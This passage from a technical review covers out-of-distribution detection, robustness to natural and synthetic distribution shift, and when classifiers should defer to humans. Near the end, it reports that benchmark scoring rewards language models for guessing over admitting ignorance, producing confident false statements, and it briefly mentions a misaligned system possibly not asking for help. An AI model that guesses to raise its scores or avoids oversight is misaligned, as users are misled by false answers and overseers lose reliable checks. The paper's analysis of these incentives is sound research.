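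Li and colleagues see a wider conflict between making a network robust to changes in its input and detecting those changes. Engineers design networks so that blur, noise or a change of position does not affect the answer. The better they succeed, the less the network's confidence helps detect such changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise-resistant speech recogniser is an early example.

Larger networks and more varied training data help. MSP's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 83% with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G, a very large one pretrained on images from the internet. On textures, it fell from 71% to 48%. But even with the larger network, a linear oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and every practical score did worse than the oracle. Some of the largest gains elsewhere came from networks whose pretraining data had included the classes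 treated as out-of-distribution. In tests of 56 models, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that a basic level of accuracy generally supports detection, but that sophisticated training methods which raise accuracy further can harm it.

### A better density model can be a worse detector

The conference version of the argument, *Position* (2025), is directed at classifiers. The extended version makes a similar case against generative models. Let $\pi$ be the share of foreign inputs in deployment, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of familiar and foreign inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign are

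$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$. One result of using $p_{\text{in}}$ alone is that models rated images of house numbers as more likely than photographs.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and foreign ones follow $N(2,1)$. The model is a bell curve $N(\mu,1)$, and the detector flags inputs far from $\mu$, where the model's density is low. The most accurate model has $\mu = 0$, but a different $\mu$ gives a better detector.

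To see why, draw a familiar input $X$ and a foreign input $Y$. The detector ranks them correctly if $|X-\mu| < |Y-\mu|$, which is the same as

$$(Y-X)(Y+X-2\mu) > 0$$

The two factors are independent normal variables with means of $2$ and $2-2\mu$ and a variance of 2. Their product is positive when both are positive or both are negative. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, $a = \Phi(\sqrt2) \approx 0.921$ and $b = \Phi(\sqrt2\,(1-\mu))$,

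$$\text{AUROC} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

This gives 85.5% for the accurate model and 91.9% for $\mu = -1$. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity it approaches 92.1%, although the model then no longer describes the data. The accurate model scores lower because it wrongly treats an input of −2 as suspicious, while a model centred far to the left treats larger inputs as more suspicious. The true ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}} = e^{2x-2}$ ranks inputs in the same order, so no detector can do better.

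Moving the model to −1 helps only if the designer knows that foreign inputs lie to the right. If they were centred on −2 instead, the moved model's AUROC would be 50%, while the accurate model's would still be 85.5%. An accurate density is therefore a sensible choice for a designer who knows nothing about the foreign inputs, even though it is not the best for any particular kind.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in real features. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a generative model with one bell curve per class. As they replaced its fitted covariance matrix step by step with a trivial one, the model described ImageNet features increasingly poorly, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose throughout. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed badly on textures.

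They add that a density depends on how finely the model divides its inputs. Suppose the familiar data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks breeds then assigns each dog breed a hundredth of the probability it assigns each cat breed. This difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect other animals.

### When detection can be learned at all

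These failures concern existing methods. A separate line of theory investigates whether any method could succeed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which continues work that Fang and colleagues published in 2022, uses the framework of PAC learning, the standard theory of how many examples an algorithm needs. The algorithm sees only familiar examples and picks a function $h$ from a fixed family. In deployment a share $\pi$ of the inputs is foreign, and the risk combines the errors on both kinds:

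$$R(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Detection is learnable if enough familiar examples bring the risk as close as desired to the lowest that any function in the family can achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

No detection algorithm can approach the lowest possible error rate for every kind of foreign input, even with unlimited training data. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all deployment inputs are foreign. In one case, the foreign inputs lie between 2 and 3, so the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors. In another, they lie between 0.9 and 1, so the best detector rejects everything in that range and is wrong about 5% of inputs. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both cases however much is collected, and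 the algorithm behaves the same way in both. Accepting inputs between 0.9 and 1 would make it wrong about 50% of inputs in the second case, while rejecting them would cause avoidable errors in the first.

Detection is more feasible when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, but the family of functions available to the detector must also be rich enough. If familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, for example, a detector with a single cut-off can reject inputs above 1 or below 0 but not both, so it needs functions that accept exactly that interval. For one setting without overlap, with a single known class and finitely many possible inputs, the family is rich enough, according to the theory, if and only if it contains every possible function, except perhaps the one that labels every input foreign.

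Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call such results highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples is enough in every case, from the weaker non-uniform learnability, where the number needed can vary between cases. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition. Detection in the strip example remains unlearnable, because no number of familiar examples would be enough to determine which world the detector is in.

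### Detecting errors instead of origins

Much of this matters less if a detector's job is to prevent mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should reject the inputs a model gets wrong, whether or not they come from the training distribution. The paper calls this out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike "the same distribution as the training data", the set of inputs a model gets right is clearly defined, so anyone with labelled test data can measure how well a monitor detects the model's errors.

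One of their examples uses a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of two. If it gets 10,000 of each and a perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened ones, the detector removes 1,960 errors but also 8,040 correct answers. The 630 errors on ordinary images, about a quarter of all errors, remain. Accuracy falls to 55.2% and then 37.9% on still brighter images, and there is no natural point at which the images become out-of-distribution.

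Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect OOD detectors for 27 test sets and two network designs. Even when the OOD inputs came from unknown classes, these detectors missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, and they missed more under covariate shift. The researchers also compared six real monitors, and the rankings changed depending on whether the monitors were scored on detecting OOD inputs or errors.

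By this standard, some of the supposed faults of confidence scores are useful. Low confidence on an ambiguous photograph of a familiar kind wrongly flags it as OOD, but is a reasonable warning that the answer may be wrong. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, finds that a threshold set to reject OOD inputs can also remove a substantial share of errors on familiar ones. High confidence on dogs that look like trucks is still a fault by either standard, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

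A system that has to handle both problems needs both kinds of information. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for rejecting inputs, which is to reject when

$$r(x) + \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

is too high. Here $r(x)$ is the expected error of the classifier on familiar inputs that look like $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of catching foreign ones. Confidence can estimate the first term. The second still requires some assumption about foreign inputs.

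*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) tested such a combination on brain recordings that a classifier had to label as normal or abnormal. The researchers made out-of-distribution versions of the recordings by, for example, doubling the sampling rate, which makes the classifier's input signals smoother. MSP detected this change with an AUROC of 38%, worse than guessing. Their own method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), reached 99%. It uses a generative model to turn each recording back into noise and checks whether the noise has the expected bell-curve distribution.

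They then let the system decline to answer, either when SITN flagged a recording or when MSP, after calibration, gave the answer less than a 60% chance of being right:

| Reason to decline | Familiar only: answered / accuracy | Familiar and altered: answered / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% / 80.5% | 100% / 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% / 80.8% | 49.5% / 80.7% |
| MSP | 88.1% / 83.8% | 89.2% / 69.3% |
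| Either | 86.9% / 84.1% | 43.7% / 84.1% |

MSP improved accuracy on familiar recordings but gave little protection against the altered ones, and SITN did the reverse. Bomatter and Gouk take this as strong support for the case against classifier scores. The result is less favourable to the extended argument against generative models, because SITN needed no foreign examples to set its threshold. Plain likelihood failed, with an AUROC of 14%, so SITN's success depends on what it computes from the generative model. The signals were altered artificially, and a recording from a patient with an unfamiliar illness might be much harder to detect.

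## Keeping accuracy when the data change

Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the new images are slightly brighter. A perfect OOD detector would flag every new scan because it comes from a new source, and the doctors would have to read them all themselves. The correct diagnoses haven't changed, so the hospital would rather have a classifier that still gets them right. Li and colleagues complain that it has become popular to detect distribution shifts rather than generalise to them.

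Training a network to ignore a change in the data can make the change harder to detect, because a detector that relies on the network's features or confidence may miss it. In medical imaging, missing the change does no harm while the diagnoses are right. But if a new scanner blurs images enough to hide small tumours, a network trained to ignore blur may report healthy tissue with its usual confidence. A separate detector that works on the raw images could notice the change, though it would also flag harmless ones.

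### Damaged photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured robustness by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs in controlled ways. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
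- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. The labels stay the same, so this is a covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the scores would then overstate how well a network copes with new ones. ImageNet-C measures average performance under changes that don't depend on the classifier, so it doesn't test robustness to adversarial examples, which an attacker designs to fool a particular classifier.

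Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so the score divides by the errors of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all images, so the relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Suppose a network misclassifies 24% of clean images and 60% of foggy ones, while AlexNet misclassifies 44% and 75%. The network's corruption error for fog is 60/75, or 80%. But fog raises its error by 36 percentage points and AlexNet's by only 31, so its relative corruption error is 36/31, or 116%.

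Results for real networks, in per cent, were:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images, but it loses slightly more accuracy going from clean images to damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. In the lower rows, two newer designs did improve on AlexNet's relative score, and in both families the larger network was more robust.

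Even slight changes to an image could change a network's answer. In a companion test that gradually rescaled a photograph, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Neither test covers every kind of image a camera might capture. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes, for instance, that ImageNet-C has no images in which something partly hides the object.

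Strong noise remains a problem for much newer systems. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) applies the same kinds of corruption to a system that labels every part of a scene. The system scored 84.5 on clean images and 82.0 under the most severe change in contrast, but under Gaussian noise its score fell from 82.3 at the lowest severity to 47.5 at the highest.

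### New photographs of the same kind

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps other researchers had used to build the originals. They did not deliberately damage the images. They then checked whether existing classifiers did as well on the new images as on the original ones.

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew on the same web collection as the original, matched the mix of keywords within each class, and labelled the images themselves according to the original instructions. This gave 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. At least ten paid workers looked at each photograph and selected it if it showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The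 researchers then chose 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images in each class.

Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random sampling could account for only about one percentage point of the drop on a set of 10,000 images.

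The obvious suspect was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had used the same test images for about ten years, keeping whatever design scored best, so some of the progress might have been specific to those images. Later networks come after more rounds of such selection, so their gains should then have shrunk or vanished on new images, and older networks should have caught up with them. Instead, the ranking hardly changed. In percentage points, the new accuracies followed the old ones closely:

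$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. This is strong evidence against the simple kind of overfitting, although Recht and colleagues note that it can't rule out a kind that lowers every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

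Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, favouring images that more workers had selected. Accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points below at 0.85, and 2.1 points above at 0.93. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website. People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones, so the new images seem to have been harder only for the classifiers.

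*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that the matching was flawed because ten or so workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. An image that 60% of all workers would select has a 38% chance of being picked by seven or more out of ten. If such images are more common in the new pool than in ImageNet, matching on the estimates lets in too many hard images. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from how Recht and colleagues built the set.

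### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the accuracies line up. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a classifier's accuracy is

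$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to the accuracies (the probit scale) makes each one linear in $s$, so plotting accuracy on one test set against accuracy on the other gives a straight line as $s$ varies. For example, if both sets have $\sigma = 1$ and the second is harder by 0.5, a classifier with 80% accuracy on the first gets 69% on the second, and one with 95% gets 90%. The better classifier loses 5 points and the other 11, although the increase in difficulty is the same for both. A smaller drop alone therefore does not show that a network is more robust than expected from its accuracy.

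In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in over 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. On the probit scale, a line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Training for longer, on more data of the same kind or with different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Raising accuracy on familiar data therefore also raises accuracy under shift, which makes this sort of robustness hard to separate from ordinary progress.

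Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a way to separate them. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy under shift that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

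On the ImageNet line above, a network that scores 75% on the old test set should score about 63% on the new one. If an engineer improves it to 80% and 68.6%, its accuracy under shift rises by more than five points, but the network is still on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. A network that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Effective robustness alone doesn't make a change worthwhile. A network that goes from 75% and 63% to 65% and 55% is 3 points above the line, but it is worse on both sets.

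Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness. Most of these methods did little or nothing to improve robustness to natural shifts. Effective robustness to damaged images correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, so success on benchmarks like ImageNet-C is a poor guide to robustness under natural shifts. There were exceptions, such as a training method based on distorted images that gave 11 points of effective robustness on artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

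Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on the rebuilt ImageNet set, a network trained with an additional 300 million images cut the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same collection was slightly below the line. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the full set, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

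### Where the line breaks

One of the clearest exceptions resembles the hospital scanner example. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another, where the staining and imaging differed. Networks that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained high when results were averaged over ten training runs of each network. Extensive training on altered copies of the images reduced it but didn't remove it. A hospital that chose among these networks by ordinary test accuracy would have learned almost nothing about how well they would work with new equipment.

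CIFAR-10 networks also depart from the line under Gaussian noise, which Miller and colleagues attribute to noise affecting small features more than large ones. Suppose one classifier uses a feature that averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second uses a feature that averages ±0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are right 84% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 83% and the second's to 62%. Noise proportional to each feature's standard deviation would lower both equally. In the experiment, the line accounted for 44% of the variation with ordinary noise and 93% with noise that varied in the same way as the images.

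The relation can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the more accurate models do worse under shift. Newer models that combine images and text don't reliably show a linear relation either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 types of corruption in which their accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

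### CLIP

The first large gains in effective robustness came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image with the names of the possible classes, so it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP, used this way, cut the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%.

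CLIP lost most of its effective robustness when the researchers fitted a classifier on top of its features using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Without such fitting, CLIP classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, and a search found almost no similar images in its training data. The researchers concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning, and that the approach is an attempt to get around it by training on so much data that nearly every input resembles something in the training set.

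In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested what makes CLIP robust. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The network trained on text stayed roughly on the usual ImageNet line, so language by itself added no robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause, and that text helps only because it lets developers use varied images without labelling them by hand. However, the network trained on text classified only 31.5% of ImageNet images correctly, so the comparison may not hold for models as accurate as CLIP.

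The robustness of models trained on varied data can't be explained entirely by training images that closely resemble the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test sets and trained new models on the rest. These models did almost as well as the originals and remained far more robust than ImageNet networks of similar accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

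### Whether broader data solve the problem

CLIP's gains are also narrower than the 75% suggests. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP beat standard networks on natural shifts but generally not on the other robustness tests in its benchmark. Broader training data seem to help when they include the kind of variation that appears in use. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the line for wildlife camera photographs but not for satellite images. They suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a camera is in a new position but not when images are always taken from above.

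Recent work fits the view that scale and variety change where models fail more than they prevent failure. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that handle both images and text, warns that strong results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images, charts, documents or unusual viewpoints. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reviews benchmarks in which such models remain fragile when their inputs change, and argues that most of these benchmarks test perception but largely neglect the reasoning that follows it.

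A model can also keep adjusting to the unlabelled images it receives in use. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) does this with CLIP and improves on the best earlier method of its kind by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four natural shifts. These gains are modest, and a hospital could not assume they would carry over to its scans.

Training on broader data still helps a great deal, because a model that has seen many kinds of scanner will fail at fewer hospitals. But it makes the remaining failures harder to anticipate. An engineer can look through ImageNet to see what is missing, but when a model was trained on a large part of the web, she often can't tell whether a good score on a new test set reflects robustness or familiarity with similar images.

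## What a system should do when it is uncertain

A classifier will fail on some inputs, however varied its training data. An uncertainty estimate prevents harm only if it changes what someone does. A hospital that prints "60%" beside a diagnosis but ignores that number when treating the patient gains nothing from a calibrated network. The usual remedy, called the reject option, is to let the classifier decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give tumour diagnosis as an example, since misdiagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable judgement takes expertise.

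### When to answer and when to defer

Chow worked out the best rule for declining in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let an error cost 1, a deferral $d$ and a right answer nothing. If the likeliest class has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the classifier should answer only when

$$1-p < d$$

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 20 times as much as having a doctor read the scan. If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a doctor's reading costs $d = 0.05$, and the network should answer only when its confidence is above 95%. Out of 1,000 scans, a calibrated network gives 700 a confidence of 99%, 200 a confidence of 90% and 100 a confidence of 60%. If it answers them all, it makes 7 + 20 + 40 = 67 errors, which cost 67. If doctors read every scan, the cost is 50. Under Chow's rule, the network answers the 700 and doctors read the other 300, which costs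 7 + 15 = 22.

Errors often differ in severity. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the general rule that a classifier should defer when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from deferring. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and a deferral 0.05. If the probability of a tumour is $q$, the answer "healthy" has an expected loss of $q$ and the answer "tumour" has an expected loss of $0.1(1-q)$. The classifier should answer "healthy" when $q$ is below 5%, answer "tumour" when it is above 50%, and defer in between, so the two answers need different confidence thresholds.

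The rule also needs accurate probabilities. In the first example, if the network is right on only 90% of the scans where it reports 99% confidence, its 700 answers contain 70 errors. The total cost is then 85, more than if doctors had read every scan. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This can help if a network is overconfident about one diagnosis but not another, though not if it is overconfident about every scan from an unfamiliar machine.

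### Most alarms about rare inputs are false

A hospital could also run an OOD detector and send every flagged scan to a doctor. Suppose that one scan in 1,000 is out-of-distribution, and that the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of familiar scans. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged scan really is out-of-distribution is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

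In 100,000 scans, the detector flags 95 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so most of its alarms are false. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Some real detectors are much worse than this imaginary one. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest of the image tests described earlier, the best detector caught only about 36% of foreign images at a 5% false-alarm rate. If one image in 1,000 were foreign, fewer than 1% of that detector's alarms would be real.

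A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 5,090 alarms would need 170 hours, and she would see a real one about every hour and three quarters. She would be right 98% of the time if she dismissed every alarm without looking, so she has little reason to stay attentive. If she overlooks half of the real ones, she and the detector together catch fewer than 48 of the 100 foreign scans.

Adding a second detector with the same error rates, and sending a scan to the reviewer only when both detectors flag it, would raise the share of alarms that are real to 27%. But that figure assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, and detectors that use the same features often fail on the same inputs. A shift that affects every input is much easier to notice. If a new scanner made all the images foreign, the share of flagged scans would rise from 5% to 95%, and the reviewer could see that something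 had changed without examining individual alarms.

### Learners that answer "I don't know"

Chow's rule allows some errors in order to defer less often. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a stricter standard, the KWIK framework, in which a learner may decline to answer but may almost never be wrong. The learner is given a set of candidate functions that includes the true one, and an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an output within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or answer "I don't know", after which it observes the true output, sometimes with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The framework also limits the number of "I don't know" answers, since otherwise a learner could succeed by never giving an output.

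One of their examples is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who they are. With 10 patrons, 10 × 9 = 90 pairs are possible. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything seen so far, and predicts an outcome only if they all imply the same one. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", and what happens that night rules out at least one pair. It can therefore give that answer at most 89 times, while a learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might give it 1,024 times, once for each possible group.

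This method resembles an ensemble that declines to answer when its members disagree, but it checks every function that could be true. An ensemble of five networks can be wrong even when all five agree. The guarantee depends on the true function being among the candidates. If it isn't, the limit on declined answers should still hold, but the answers the learner does give may be wrong.

Never guessing can also mean declining to answer very often. Suppose each example has $n$ yes-or-no features, and the answer is "yes" only when certain ones are all present. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. A KWIK learner, which never guesses, may have to decline on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. With 40 features, that is about a million declined answers, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses.

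*Reliable prediction*, a forum wiki page, considers KWIK learning for a system that predicts how a human would answer a question. The system would give a prediction when it expects the prediction to be reliable, and otherwise collect the human's real answer as training data.

### Asking for help when errors are irreversible

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't learn by trial and error because some of its mistakes would be irreparable. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes it, and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the difference between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and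 its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Small risks add up quickly in a product. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

The agent has to infer something about inputs it has not asked about, so the paper assumes "local generalisation": copying what the mentor did for a similar input adds a risk of at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

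Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, although the mentor herself is perfectly safe. For example, suppose $L = 1$ and the range of inputs is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. Over a million rounds, an agent that has asked about only 100 sections has to guess almost every time, and half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but after about half a million of them, the agent's chance of survival is about four in a million.

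The result is positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In some rounds, chosen at random, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with her. In other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy proposes only if the mentor took the same action on a similar past input. Otherwise, it queries her. The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the similarity check, a form of OOD detection, limits how much harm each difference can cause. As $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor tend to zero.

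The share of rounds in which the system asks a question can fall very slowly. For inputs made of $n$ numbers, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is 100,000 questions when $n=1$ and about 720,000 when $n=10$. Halving the share of questions allowed by the bound at $n=10$ would take over four trillion times as many rounds. This is an upper limit, so a better algorithm might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't show that the method would be practical for images.

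The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to pursue an application if no available mentor is almost always safe. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks for help, which could be a heavy burden given the alarm arithmetic. The theorem covers only an agent that runs this algorithm, so it does not address whether a misaligned system would ask for help.

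### Why language models guess

A language model could follow Chow's rule by answering "I don't know" when its chance of being right is too low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing instead. Part of the problem arises in the initial training on text, where a model can't work out a fact such as a stranger's birthday from other facts because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model's predicted error rate on birthdays after this training is at least 20%. Later training could teach it to decline, but most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks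 examined in the paper grade this way.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six of them right and scores 76, although it also makes 24 false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

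$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. This is Chow's rule with $d = 1-t$. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points, so the first model still scores 70 and the second only 4. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the change, since one more specialised test would have little influence beside all the tests that reward guessing.

The argument shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing it causes. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. It tested 20 models on a mix of answerable questions and questions that have no definite answer as posed, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight. Models declined to answer almost every question in one set about famous unknowns, but almost none in a set of medical questions with details missing. Llama 3.1 was hardly better at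 declining with 405 billion parameters than with 8 billion. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than their ordinary counterparts, and often gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. The paper also tested one model after each stage of its training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made it decline less often, as the argument would predict.

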